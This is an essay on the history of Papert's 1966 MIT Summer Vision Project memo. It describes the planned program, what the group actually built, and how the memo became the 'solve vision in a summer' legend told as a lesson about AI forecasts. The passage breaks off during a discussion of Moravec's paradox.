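# The 1966 MIT Summer Vision Project and its use as a lesson about AI forecasts

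## What the memo of July 1966 proposed

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) is a short memo dated July 7, 1966, that Seymour Papert wrote for the artificial intelligence (AI) group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It set out a program in ten parts, with names against each part, that would pick out balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background in July and go on to tools and cups in August. This was more specific than the plan in a story that people in AI like to tell about the memo. In that story, Papert or Marvin Minsky, also of MIT, expected one or a few students to solve computer vision, the field that tries to get machines to work out from a camera's picture what is in front of the camera, in a single summer. Jayatilaka (2023), in the blog post *Dump*, similarly describes the memo as a plan "to solve most open problems in computer vision within 1966 Summer".

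### The group and its machines

The AI group was one of seventeen in Project MAC, a research programme that MIT set up in the spring of 1963 with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Department of Defense. MAC stood for both Machine-Aided Cognition and Multiple-Access Computer, and the programme's main piece of engineering was a large computer that many people could use at once.

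Minsky's chapter in Project MAC's progress report for July 1965 to July 1966 describes the project that the vision work supported. The group wanted a machine that could take a simple command and, without help, find, grasp and assemble the parts of a small mechanical device. It had a PDP-6 computer, a hydraulic industrial arm donated by the American Machine and Foundry Company, and two cameras. One was an ordinary television camera. The other, called the vidisector, measured the light at whichever points of the scene a program specified, so the computer did not have to take in a whole picture at once. The PDP-6 had a working memory of about 16,000 words, and the group expected a new one of 262,144 words that summer.

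Minsky called the months from August 1965 to April 1966 a tool-building phase. By the end of it, the arm could intercept a thrown ball, which took little vision because the ball was a small, bright, moving spot whose shape the program did not need to analyse. The arm could also find a cube on a table and pick it up. In the next planned demonstration, it would build a specified structure from objects piled on a table. Minsky expected this demonstration to be the first to need a truly complex visual system.

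There were decent reasons to think such a system was within reach. Larry Roberts had finished an MIT doctoral thesis on the subject three years earlier, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (Mackworth, 1976) explains the method from the version Roberts published in 1965. A first program reduced a photograph to a line drawing. A second tried to match the lines to views of three stored solids (a cube, a rectangular wedge and a hexagonal prism), which it could stretch, turn, move and join together.

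Trying every solid in every position would have taken too long. Roberts noticed that an object's corners and faces stay connected in the same way when the object is stretched or turned a little, so the program could use those connections to choose a likely model. It then paired at least four points on the model with points in the drawing and calculated the transformation H = RP that carried the model's points onto the drawing's. R places the model in the world, and P is the camera's projection, which was known beforehand. R = HP⁻¹ therefore gives the object's shape and position, except for its distance from the camera. The program found the distance by assuming that the object's lowest face rested on the ground. It rejected the model if the points fitted badly; otherwise it deleted the lines the model explained and began again on the rest.

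The second reason was a program from inside the group, Adolfo Guzman's POLYBRICK, which took a drawing of a heap of boxes, some partly hidden behind others, and listed which corners belonged to which box. *Some Aspects of Pattern Recognition by Computer* (Guzman, 1967) describes how the program sorted the corners by the number and slope of the lines that met there. Corners with three lines running in the same three directions went into one class, since they had to come from parallel boxes. Within a class, the program gave each corner a three-digit binary number, with each digit showing which way the edge in one of the three directions ran from that corner. Two corners at the ends of the same edge differ in exactly one digit, so the program could look for a corner's missing neighbours by number and then check that they lined up, even where another box covered the edge between them.

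Guzman converted each picture by hand into a list of corners, coordinates and connections, with no noise or perspective, so POLYBRICK never processed a photograph. The program would find boxes in a hexagonal prism. Roberts's three solids all had flat faces, which left out balls and cylinders. Nobody in the group yet had a dependable way to turn the light readings of a real camera into the clean descriptions POLYBRICK needed. Nine of the ten parts of Papert's plan are mostly about that problem.

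### The goals and the timetable

Papert wanted to make good use of the group's summer workers in building "a significant part of a visual system". He chose vision partly because the task could be divided into pieces that people could write on their own, but that would together form something complex enough to be "a real landmark in the development of 'pattern recognition'". The structure of the program was fixed for a first phase ending sometime in July. Papert left the second phase open and invited everyone to help plan it.

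Papert gave the system three general goals. The first, figure-ground analysis, meant dividing a vidisector picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The second, region description, meant listing the shape and surface properties of each part of the picture. Papert thought these two goals were inseparable in practice, because a program can hardly tell object from background without studying shapes and surfaces. The third was object identification, in which the system would name an object by matching its description against a vocabulary of known objects. It could not have named an object for which nobody had written a description.

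Papert's memo divided the work into a series of subgoals, so that a simple version would be running quickly and could then be elaborated. For July, the scenes would hold balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a uniform background. Each face would have a single, distinct colour or texture. MIT's library catalogues the memo as AIM-100 and dates it July 1. The memo itself is dated July 7, which left a little over three weeks for the July subgoal.

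The first priority for August was the same kinds of object with complicated surfaces and backgrounds. Papert's examples were a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, and a cylindrical battery. The class of objects would then widen to "tools, cups, etc."

The July goal was sensible, and in some respects easier than what Roberts had already achieved, since no object would hide another. The August goal was harder. The July rules guaranteed that each face of an object would appear in the picture as one even patch, and much of the planned program depended on this. The faces of a cigarette pack don't appear that way, because they have printing on them. Guzman noted a few months later that a box with small letters on its sides tends to produce many small regions, which a program has to recognise as unimportant, use as clues to the larger face around them, and then ignore. Cups are harder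 still, because the gap inside a cup's handle is a hole in its outline, and Papert had put off holes to "later versions" of the boundary program. There is also no mention of overlapping objects in the August list, so even complete success would not have extended to an ordinary cluttered desk.

### The planned program

Papert split the work into ten lettered parts and put names to each.

| Part | Job | Assigned to |
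|---|---|---|
| (a) Quality functions | Measure surface properties: light intensity through three colour filters, colour ratios, texture, and how these change from point to point | Speciner, with Gosper |
| (b) Quality distribution analysis | Choose the measurements that suit the scene | Simpson |
| (c) Preliminary region proposal | Find connected patches where the chosen measurement is "constant" | Sussman |
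| (d) Symbolic picture model | Keep a record of the areas covered and the regions found, and call (c) until satisfied | Lamport |
| (e) File of property lists | Store the facts about each region | Sussman and Lamport |
| (f) Principal boundary | Rescan each region in finer detail and list the points of its outer edge in order | Sussman, consulting Greenblatt and Gosper |
| (g) Curve properties | Test stretches of boundary for being straight, convex, elliptical or smooth | White, Geffner, Simpson |
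| (h) Curve segmentation | Describe each boundary as a series of segments | White, Geffner, Simpson |
| (i) Global surface properties | Detect shading, highlights and gradual changes of texture, and later the shape and tilt of surfaces | Benjamin, Speciner |
| (j) Object identification and high-level executive | Name the objects and direct the other parts | Henneman, Guzman, Sussman |

Papert singled out starting from surfaces, rather than from lines or contours, as the program's original feature. Roberts had instead gone from the photograph to lines, and then from lines to solids.

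A cylinder, which Papert used as an illustration in part (h), shows how the parts of the plan were meant to work together. Suppose a red cylinder with a white top stands on a grey table, and the camera looks down on it slightly. The vidisector reads each point three times, through three filters. To use invented figures, the readings might be 80, 40 and 20 on the brightly lit strip of the red side, and 40, 20 and 10 towards the shaded edge. Brightness has halved, but the first reading is still twice the second and four times the third. A program that grouped points by brightness could easily cut the curved side in two, a mistake that Guzman later warned of with a drawing of such a cylinder. Grouping by colour ratio keeps the side whole. Part (a) computes both brightness and colour ratios, and part (b) has to select the measurement that works.

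Part (c) then gathers neighbouring points with the same ratio into a region, and part (d) repeats this until every point in the picture has been assigned to a region. Apart from the table, there are two regions, the white top and the red side. Part (e) starts a property list for each, which records its surface quality, size, boundary length, boundary points, the upright rectangle that just encloses it, its moments (numbers that summarise how its area is spread out) and the regions it touches. The top and side are therefore listed as each other's neighbours.

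So far the outlines are rough. Part (f) goes back to the camera's picture inside each enclosing rectangle, at finer resolution, and traces the outer edge as an ordered string of points. Parts (g) and (h) turn the string into a geometric description. *Figure Boundary Description Routines for the PDP-6 Vision Project* (White, 1966), written that September, describes programs for this kind of work, which fitted the best straight line or the best piece of a conic, the family of curves that includes the ellipse, to a sequence of points.

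The outline of the white top is a single closed curve, which Papert describes as "Convex, smooth". The outline of the red side has four segments: a straight line down one edge, a curve that bulges outwards along the bottom, a straight line up the other edge, and a curve that bends inwards at the top, where it meets the white ellipse. The two lines are parallel, and so are the two curves. The property lists include all of these details.

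The remaining step was to name the object. Papert proposed a list of rules for this, each pairing a pattern with an action. The program would compare the pattern with a region's property list and, if they matched, carry out the action, which might change the list. The description of the cylinder's two faces would serve as a pattern, so the program would label a region "cylinder" if it had those four segments and lay next to a smooth convex region. A programmer could add a new object by adding its description, without changing the rest of the program. Papert wanted that flexibility above all, and the group already had a suitable language in CONVERT, in which a program consists largely of patterns paired with replacements. Guzman had helped to design CONVERT and had written POLYBRICK in it.

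According to Papert, most actions would change nothing, but some could run a complex CONVERT program that could call any function in the system. A rule could therefore, in principle, make the program examine the picture again. This might have been needed quite often. Seen from directly above, the same cylinder is a white disc with a smooth convex outline, and so is a white ball. They differ only in shading, since a ball darkens towards its edge and a flat top does not, and part (i) was meant to handle shading. Guzman discussed views of this kind, using cones as the example, and concluded that a program could do little to identify the object correctly without information that it was dealing with such a view.

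### The summer workers

The memo's assignments name eleven people. Seven of them are in Project MAC's progress report, which lists the programme's personnel up to July 1, 1966, six days before the memo. Gerald Sussman, who coordinated the project's meetings, was an undergraduate. Guzman and Geffner were research assistants, whom the report lists among the graduate students, and Guzman submitted a master's thesis in January 1967. Gosper, Henneman and Lamport were on the research staff. Lamport wrote up part of the summer's work in *Summer Vision Programs* in October 1966 and later had no memory of the document. Greenblatt appears as a technical assistant in the general list and as research staff in the AI group's list.

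The other four, Speciner, Simpson, Benjamin and White, are on neither list. They may have been students who arrived for the summer after the lists closed, but that is a guess.

Sussman, an undergraduate, was at the centre of the plan. He had a share in four of the ten parts, more than anyone else, including the region finder, on which everything later depended, and the final step of naming objects. The plan also included paid programmers and a graduate student who had just written one of the group's better vision programs, so the popular picture of a lone undergraduate is wrong, and "a group of students" is only partly right.

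### How much the group expected

Papert asked for a limited system, built in stages. The July target followed from earlier work, while the August target was very ambitious for a few weeks' programming. He did not write that the team would solve computer vision that summer, or that it would meet the August goals by September.

Minsky recorded his expectations at about the same time in the Project MAC report. He judged the whole problem "difficult, but in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one", and thought that earlier attempts had failed because their systems were too small, not because their techniques were poor. He expected a "first-generation system for seeing" to be running that fall. But he also called the analysis of real three-dimensional scenes the hardest problem facing the project and wrote that it would "occupy most of our attention for an indefinite period", which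 is hard to reconcile with a belief that one summer would be enough.

The memo is a work plan, so it is poor evidence of what Papert or Minsky privately thought or told Sussman. Papert may have believed the project could get as far as identifying cups and tools, or he may have listed them so that the eleven people would have enough work for August, and the memo would read the same either way.

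## What the group built, and when the memo's goals were met

By the end of the summer of 1966, the group had a set of separate programs, most of them for the early stages of Papert's plan. *Sides 21* (Greenblatt and Sordillo, 1966) describes one that used the light readings of a picture to locate the lines forming the sides of a solid or flat figure. The MIT A.I. Laboratory's *Bibliography* (1970) credits the program to Greenblatt and Jack Holloway, and only the description to Donald Sordillo. The programs in Lamport's 25-page *Summer Vision Programs* started from a square array of numbers describing a scene, so other programs had to read the camera. Lamport has since said that the document is "of no technical interest", except as evidence of an early habit of precise documentation. White's curve-fitting programs were also ready by September.

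By January 1967 the group also had programs for naming objects, though these worked on a different kind of input. Guzman's master's thesis includes programs that compared a scene with a stored description and picked out the objects that matched it, whatever their size or position. The scene could include curved objects, but every object had to be in full view, and the programs needed the same clean, hand-made input as POLYBRICK. Six months after the memo, the group had programs for both ends of Papert's plan but had no dependable way to join them.

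### Finding bodies without knowing what they are

In Project MAC's report for July 1967 to July 1968, Minsky and Papert wrote that the group's methods of the previous year had needed a stored model of each kind of object, such as a cube or a pyramid. Guzman's next program, SEE, did not need these models. It used the corners in a line drawing as evidence about which regions belonged to the same body.

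SEE drew different evidence from each type of corner. At a Y, where three lines meet and every angle between them is less than 180 degrees, it linked each pair of the three surrounding regions. At an arrow, where two barbs meet a shaft, it linked only the two regions on either side of the shaft. At a T, where one line stops against another, it recorded no link, because a T usually appears where one object hides part of another.

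A cube seen from slightly above shows three faces that meet at a Y, which gives each pair of faces one link. The three edges that run out from the Y end in arrows, and each arrow gives a second link to the faces on either side of its shaft, so every pair has two links. SEE first joined faces that shared two or more links into a nucleus, and then divided the more weakly linked faces among the nuclei. If two cubes touched, a corner of one might fall on a corner of the other and create a false link, but a single link was too weak to merge two nuclei.

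SEE could handle overlapping objects, which Papert's July goal did not require. It fell short of the memo's final goal because it separated the bodies in a drawing without naming them. It also still needed a clean drawing.

In July 1969, B. G. Baumgart of Stanford University's AI laboratory found that nobody at MIT could yet reliably supply SEE with real input. *Notes on a Visit to M.I.T* (Baumgart, 1969) reports that Guzman complained about this. Gosper thought SEE was useless for the same reason, and could not see what anyone would do with its output either. Greenblatt, who had worked on SIDES 21 three years before, was again writing a program to find edges, and told Baumgart that it was meant to feed SEE. The program depended on a good deal of hand tuning, of what Baumgart called "cheat-factors, bias-constants, fudge-variables and petty heuristics".

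Greenblatt was doing this for a demonstration. In 1968 Minsky and Papert had expected that sometime in 1969 they would show the computer a structure of children's blocks and have it build a copy. When Baumgart visited, Greenblatt had worked full time on the copying program for two weeks, and Gosper could demonstrate the arm picking up cubes. The group's next progress report, which covers some work up to February 1970, does not mention a finished copying demonstration.

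Greenblatt also expected robot research at MIT to pause after the demonstration, because people there would rather work on chess, language or mathematical theory. I doubt that a lack of interest explains much of the slow progress in vision, though. Vision and manipulation were still the largest part of the group's research in 1968, and the next report lists at least a dozen people working on them.

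### From a picture to a name

The group did eventually connect its programs. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, describe a complete chain that ran from a picture to the name of an object:

- Thomas Binford's TOPOLOGIST turned the picture into lines. Binford was also experimenting with grouping similar neighbouring points into regions and tracing their boundaries, which is close to what Papert had planned in 1966.
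- H. N. Mahabala's SETUP tidied the lines. Lines that a program finds in a real picture rarely meet exactly at the corners, so SETUP treated each one as a narrow strip and used the strips to decide which lines joined, crossed or continued each other.
- SEE grouped the regions between the lines into bodies.
- Patrick Winston's program recognised some of the bodies, such as wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks.

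Winston's program could also learn the names of structures from examples. The experimenter showed it an arch, then showed it two touching blocks with a third on top and labelled this "not an arch". The program then added a rule that the supports of an arch must not touch.

This chain is the group's first well-documented method for naming objects in a picture, but Minsky and Papert gave no figures for how often the names were right. The objects they listed also did not include balls or cylinders, two of the three kinds in Papert's July scenes. Other members had only begun to work on curved objects. Berthold Horn had a program that could reconstruct the shape of a sphere from its shading if the sphere was all one colour and the light came from a compact source. Lawrence Krakauer was trying to analyse a bowl of fruit from the highlights on it.

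### Why the group thought vision was hard

Minsky and Papert called such a chain a horizontal vision system and had little faith in the approach, though they had just built one. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had been "rather fruitless", and that almost all had followed the same plan. A program removed noise from the picture, sharpened its features, extracted edges and corners, grouped these into objects, and identified the objects. Each stage worked on the output of the stage before, including its mistakes.

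In a hypothetical chain of five stages, each right 90% of the time and with independent mistakes, all five would be right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 98% of the time.

Minsky and Papert also argued that some questions could not be answered at the stage where they came up, so improving each stage would not have been enough. Their example was a picture of three dull white cubes against a dark background. Arnold Griffith measured the light along horizontal scans of 1,000 points each, and even this simple scene produced confusingly varied signals. One cube had a highlight along its front edge and a spot of dirt on a corner, and its top reflected the bright cube above it. Shadows made edges on the background, while some real edges between two white faces hardly showed up. A program that examines only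 a few neighbouring points often cannot distinguish the edge of an object from other changes in brightness without information about where the lamp is or what shape the object is likely to be.

Minsky and Papert's list of things that defeat a horizontal system includes textures and decorations. Papert's rules for the July scenes would have kept out some of the difficulties on that list, so the 1969 diagnosis explains why the August goals were hard better than it explains any failure to meet the July goals.

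Their alternative was a vertical vision system, in which a guess about an object could send the program back to the picture for more evidence. Papert's 1966 plan had partly allowed this, since a rule for naming objects could call any other part of the program, but the new design made it the normal way of working.

It was supposed to help with missing lines, for example. If an edge finder misses a line inside an object, SEE may merge two objects into one or split one into two. A program designed for scenes of flat-faced blocks can guess where the missing line should be. It might try a line running inwards from a corner where the outline bends in, or one that continues an edge it has already found. It then checks only those places.

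Minsky and Papert estimated that this would produce tens of candidate lines, whereas a blind search would have to consider thousands. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that noise causes the edge detector to report a false edge in one place out of a hundred. A search of 5,000 places would produce about 50 false edges, but a check of 30 proposed lines would usually produce none. The program can therefore use a more sensitive test and find faint edges it would otherwise miss.

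Griffith already had a complete system that proposed and checked lines in this way. Richard Orban's ERASER applied a similar idea to shadows. It used corner types and the brightness of regions to find lines that were probably shadow edges, deleted them, and sent the drawing back to SETUP before SEE received it. These were promising pieces of a vertical system, but Minsky and Papert admitted that they did not yet have enough experience with the approach to discuss it in the abstract. The approach was still the plan at the end of 1970, when *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) gave its section on vision the subtitle "Toward Heterarchical Programs".

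### When each goal was met

Programs that could deal with printed surfaces, busy backgrounds and everyday objects came much later and used a different approach. Yuille and Kersten (2026) write in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that researchers long studied object recognition mainly on simplified images of edges and features. Progress on real photographs came from programs that learned from large numbers of examples. Viola and Jones published an influential face detector in 2001, and Felzenszwalb and colleagues had success with other classes of object in 2008. Most of the field then moved to deep neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of simple units and learn the strengths of the connections between them.

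Many of these networks are feedforward: each layer uses only the output of earlier layers. This design resembles the horizontal system that Minsky and Papert had given up on. It probably works because training adjusts all the layers together to improve the final answer, whereas the MIT group wrote each stage separately. The layers also pass on graded numbers instead of a firm decision such as "edge" or "no edge", so a later layer can still combine a faint signal with evidence from elsewhere in the picture. Minsky and Papert were right about the programs of their time, but naming objects turned out not to require returning to the picture.

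Meta's Segment Anything Model 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase naming an object and outlines everything in a photograph or video that matches it. It performs Papert's figure-ground analysis and object identification in one step, with a vocabulary far larger than anyone could have written by hand in 1966.

| Goal in the memo | Planned for | First documented success | Conditions | Rough overrun |
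|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and describe the outlines of simple objects | July 1966 | August to September 1966 | Separate programs, with no published success rates | Up to two months |
| Name simple solids in a camera's picture | Summer 1966 | 1969 or early 1970 | Blocks, wedges and pyramids; no record of balls or cylinders | About three years |
| Handle complicated surfaces and backgrounds | August 1966 | 2001 to 2008 | Trained detectors for faces, then for other classes of object | 35 to 42 years |
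| Recognise tools, cups and similar objects | August 1966 | By the late 2010s | Networks trained on many labelled photographs | About 50 years |

The dates depend on what counts as success. Roberts had matched photographs of blocks to stored models in 1963, so one could argue that part of the second goal was met before Papert set it. The dates for the August goals are less exact, because they come from the general history of the field rather than from a test on cigarette packs and cups. Even so, the group was a few years late with the simple blocks in the July goals, while the field was several decades late with the cups in the August goals, and that difference is too large to be explained by uncertainty about the dates.

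### Whether machines can now see

The work is done by the memo's standard, since programs that find and name objects are now ordinary commercial products. Yuille and Kersten describe computer vision as a trillion-dollar industry and note that machines now outperform people at some visual tasks. Machines also do not share some human lapses, such as failing to notice a gorilla in the room while attending to something else.

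Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the MIT laboratory that grew out of Papert's group, applied a more demanding standard in 2018. He wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* that the idea that computer vision is a solved problem is "nowhere near the truth". In one of his examples, a vision system for a self-driving car mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of black and white tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. No human driver would make this mistake, if only because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are not.

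Brooks explained that redness is harder to detect than it seems, because the light a red surface sends to the camera also depends on the lighting. People allow for this without noticing, using shadows, neighbouring colours and their knowledge of what colour a thing should be. Papert's colour ratios would not have been enough, because they change when the colour of the light changes. Brooks guessed that human perception relies on perhaps a hundred such tricks, and argued that a robot looking after an elderly person would need them to understand a request for "that red one, over there".

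The stop sign is an old example, and someone placed the tape deliberately to fool one particular system. It shows that a network can name objects well without using the cues people use, but it is little evidence of how often current systems fail. A more general weakness has lasted longer. Yuille and Kersten still regard human vision as the gold standard for many tasks, and report that vision programs generally struggle with pictures from a source that differs significantly from their training data. A program can therefore score well on thousands of test photographs of cups and do much worse with a different camera in a different kind of kitchen, where a person would hardly notice the change.

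## How the memo became the story of solving vision in a summer

The earliest printed version of the story that later writers cite is in Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993), published 27 years after Papert's memo. Margaret Boden repeated it in her history of cognitive science, *Mind as Machine* (2006), citing Crevier, and Szeliski took it from Boden for his textbook *Computer Vision* (2nd ed., 2022). In this version, Minsky asked Gerald Sussman, one of his undergraduates, to spend the summer of 1966 linking a camera to a computer and having the machine report what was in view.

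The three books count as one piece of evidence, because Szeliski relied on Boden and Boden relied on Crevier. Its value depends on who told Crevier. Minsky is an obvious candidate, since Crevier cites observations by Minsky, Herbert Simon and other leading figures in the field, according to a review in Publishers Weekly. If Minsky did supply the story, it is a participant's memory of events more than two decades earlier. But Crevier could also have heard it from someone who had only heard it from others, and the review is too general to settle the question.

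Szeliski knew that the story did not fit the memo, and he added a footnote saying that Papert had written the memo and that the project had involved "a whole cohort of students". This is closer to the truth, though some of the eleven people on the project were paid staff. A reader who skips the footnote will still think it was the work of only Minsky and one undergraduate. Some later retellings cite the memo for the words about linking a camera to a computer, which do not appear in it.

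Szeliski's book uses the story to illustrate a wider claim, which it also credits to Boden, that early AI researchers thought logic and planning were harder than perception. That could be true of the field as a whole even if Minsky never said anything like it to Sussman. But it fits poorly with what Minsky wrote in 1966, when he called the analysis of real scenes the hardest problem facing the robot project.

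### An older version, told aloud

The story was probably circulating long before Crevier published it. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute who helped to develop learning methods for neural networks, recalled in *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018) that he heard it as a graduate student. He dated his move from physics to neuroscience to 1978, so he probably heard it in the 1970s. In that version, Minsky's group won an ARPA grant to build a robot that could play ping-pong, then realised it had forgotten to ask for money for a vision program and gave the job to a graduate student as a summer project.

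Some of this may be based on real events. By April 1966 the group's arm could intercept a thrown ball, a task similar to playing ping-pong. The claim that the group forgot about vision is less plausible, since the arm already used a camera to find a cube on a table.

Sejnowski was recalling the anecdote forty years later and could have mixed it up with versions he met in between. However, his version has a graduate student where the books have Sussman, and it includes a ping-pong robot that is missing from Szeliski's account, so he is unlikely to have got those details from the same chain of books. This makes it more likely that people who knew the MIT group, or knew people in it, were telling some form of the story within about a decade of the project.

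The story probably did not begin with someone misreading the memo, although the memo later became part of it. A library catalogue dates the online copy of Papert's memo to 2004. Once it was online, anyone could compare the story with the plan, but several people presented the memo as proof of the story. Sejnowski read its opening sentence to his audience and added that people had thought vision "would be really easy". Papert's next sentence described the planned system as complex enough to be a landmark, which suggests that he did not expect the work to be easy.

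### How the task grew

In July 2016 Chris Sweeney sent a link to the memo to a laboratory mailing list at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to mark the project's fiftieth anniversary. Sweeney wrote that the task was to recognise objects in an image, and that "they" had thought it simple enough to give to undergraduates. Matthew Turk replied within the hour that this was only partly true. *50 years of computer vision* (Turk, 2016) is the main published objection from someone who had heard Minsky talk about the project.

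In the version told in the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, Minsky gave the job to "a couple of undergrads" and expected them to solve the problem by the end of the summer.

The table compares five versions with the memo. A dagger (†) marks a detail that departs from it.

| Version | Who set the task | Who received it | Task | Expected date | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papert's memo, 1966 | Papert | Eleven named people | Part of a visual system, beginning with balls, bricks and cylinders | July for simple scenes, August for harder ones | None, as it is a plan |
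| Sejnowski, as heard in about the 1970s | Minsky's group | One graduate student† | A vision program for a ping-pong robot† | End of the summer | Vision took many decades |
| Szeliski, following Boden and Crevier | Minsky† | Sussman alone† | Link a camera to a computer† and get it to describe what it saw | End of the summer | The problem turned out to be harder |
| Sweeney, 2016 | "They", at MIT | Undergraduates only† | Object recognition in general† | A few months | Thousands of people still working on it |
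| Jayatilaka, 2023 | Papert | Not stated | Most open problems in computer vision† | Summer 1966 | Unfinished after 57 summers |
| xkcd | Minsky† | A couple of undergraduates† | Get a computer with a camera to identify objects, and solve the problem† | End of the summer | Still being worked on half a century later |

The story came to name Minsky instead of Papert because Minsky was better known and people remember him as the founder of the laboratory. The number of students also varies between tellings.

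The change in the task matters more. In the books' version, the computer only has to describe what it sees. A program could do that by correctly reporting a cube on a table, so this version is a fair, if loose, summary of what Papert called region description and object identification. It does not include the word "solve". *Object recognition* is the name of a whole research field, and the term leaves out every limit Papert set for the July scenes.

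How badly the project seems to have failed depends on those limits. The group was about three years late if the goal was only to handle Papert's simple scenes. But if the goal was to recognize objects in general, a program that could name a few kinds of block hardly counts as a start.

Some people exaggerated the task even when they had the memo. Sweeney and Jayatilaka both linked to it, and Jayatilaka correctly named Papert as its author but still described it as a plan to solve most of the field's open problems. Papert is partly to blame. He put "tools, cups, etc." on the list for August, and a program that could reliably find any tool or cup in an ordinary room would have been a large step towards general object recognition. An unsympathetic reader could reasonably conclude that Papert had no idea how large a step it was.

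### What the participants remembered

Turk, who had been in a class where Minsky talked about the project, reported that the group was "not so naïve" and that the memo described a specific early project, not object recognition in general or the whole of computer vision. Minsky told the class that the group had put Sussman, an undergraduate, in charge to bring in "fresh eyes" and shake things up a bit.

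Other evidence supports Minsky's account of the project's scope. Turk pointed out that Papert had written of "a" significant part of "a" visual system, and the July rules confirm that he had something limited in mind. But the memo contains nothing like the explanation about fresh eyes. Papert gave Sussman a large part in the project but did not say why.

That reason matters because the legend depends on inferring that Minsky must have thought the job was easy, since he gave it to an undergraduate. If he wanted someone without settled habits, the inference fails. It is also weak because Sussman was not a beginner. He was nineteen and two years away from his bachelor's degree, but he had been involved in AI research at MIT since 1964, and two years was a respectable amount of experience in a field as young as computer vision.

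There are good reasons to be careful with Turk's report, though. It is second-hand, Turk did not say when the class took place, and "not so naïve" may be his summary rather than Minsky's words. Minsky also had a reason to favor this explanation. By the time he taught the class, he may well have heard the story told as a joke at his expense, and choosing people new to the problem on purpose sounds much better than failing to see that it was hard.

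Sejnowski reported a conversation that is more favourable to the legend. In 2006 he met Minsky at the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 summer meeting that AI researchers usually treat as the start of their field. Sejnowski had always thought the ping-pong story was apocryphal, and asked whether it was true. Minsky told him that he had the facts wrong, because "we assigned it to undergraduates" and not to a graduate student.

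Taken at face value, Minsky's remark confirms the story. He could have denied it, but he corrected only one detail, in a way that made him look worse. People generally have less reason to invent statements that embarrass them, so in that respect the remark deserves more weight than what he told Turk's class.

Minsky's reply to Sejnowski was also a joke, told at an anniversary party to someone who had just repeated a funny story. His silence about the story's other details is weak evidence that he accepted them, because the Project MAC report for that year contradicts one of them, that the group had forgotten to plan for vision. He also did not tell Sejnowski what he had expected the undergraduates to achieve. The two reports of Minsky's words agree that undergraduates had a leading part in the project, but they differ in tone, and only Turk's covers how much the group expected.

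Sejnowski was not a neutral witness either. In the same lecture he blamed Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, for stopping research on the approach he later spent his career on. He described their doubts about networks with more layers as a mistaken intuition, and he used the summer project as an earlier example of intuition going wrong. His view of their work may have affected how he heard the answer, and the answer suited his lecture, but this is no reason to think that he made up the conversation.

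Leslie Lamport wrote the only first-hand account by someone who worked on the programs, and it is very short. In a later note on *Summer Vision Programs*, he recalled spending the summer of 1966 "doing Lisp programming for a computer vision project" and did not mention any expectation that the project would solve vision. This omission is weak evidence that no one expected it to, since he was explaining an old document he no longer remembered writing, and a programmer with one part to finish might never have heard what Minsky hoped for. Szeliski, Sejnowski and Turk all pass on what Minsky did or said, but none of them quotes Sussman, who would know best whether Minsky gave him the task.

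### Whether Minsky made a separate request

The story in the books could still be true if it describes a conversation rather than the memo. Minsky might have told Sussman in May or June to spend the summer getting the computer to describe what its camera saw. Papert could then have turned the idea into a plan for eleven people, dated July 7.

Several things favour this reading. In the story, Minsky sets the task, whereas someone merely garbling the memo would be more likely to name Papert. The story was probably circulating decades before the memo was online. Turk's account also implies that someone chose Sussman for the role for a reason, and a choice like that usually involves a conversation.

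Minsky's forecast also fits the story, since he expected a first working system that fall. Someone who believed that could easily have asked a student to have the computer describing simple scenes by September. The detail about linking a camera has some basis too, because the group built an adaptor that let any standard closed-circuit television camera plug into the PDP-6. The adaptor was hardware, so it was not among the ten parts of Papert's plan, which were all programs.

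The memo doesn't disprove any of this. Papert wrote it to tell the summer workers who would do what. He had no reason to record how Sussman got involved or what Minsky had told him a month earlier, so the memo would probably read the same whether or not the conversation took place. It does show that by July 7 nobody was leaving the job to one student, so if Minsky ever had such a plan, it lasted a few weeks at most.

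A simpler explanation doesn't need an extra event. Sussman was an undergraduate who coordinated a summer project on vision, and Minsky was the senior figure in the group. People retelling the story could have left out the other ten people and replaced Papert with Minsky. Stories about famous people often change in this way, and the varying details (a graduate student, one undergraduate, several undergraduates) suggest that this one did.

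Minsky or Papert quite likely asked Sussman in person to take on the work, since somebody must have asked him. It is much less likely that either of them expected him to solve computer vision. Even in the books' version, he was asked to do much less than that, and no witness reports hearing Minsky or Papert say that the problem would be solved by the end of the summer. An account from Sussman, who is still a professor at MIT, would be the best evidence of what Minsky asked for. Crevier's notes could at least show whether the published version came from someone who was there.

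## What the episode is used to show about AI forecasts

Few named writers draw a lesson about forecasting from the summer project itself. The clearest example is Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jitendra Malik* episode (2020), the host described the project as something for ten students to "work on and solve that summer" and asked why people underestimate vision. Malik accepted the description and offered two explanations. Sejnowski and the xkcd comic used the legend in much the same way. An appendix to course notes, *overly optimistic ai claims*, lists it under "Marvin Minsky (1966)", along with a 1958 prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

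Most careful writing on AI forecasts argues from early optimism in general. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Minsky, Herbert Simon and Claude Shannon but leaves out the summer project, although Mitchell had described it in a 2019 book for general readers. Armstrong's five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* also leave it out.

### Seeing feels easy

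Malik's first explanation was that most human vision is unconscious. People notice the difficulty of proving a theorem or playing chess but not of seeing a cup, so vision feels as though it should be easy to program. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He thought this was because the senses and muscles had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning was only a thin layer on top.

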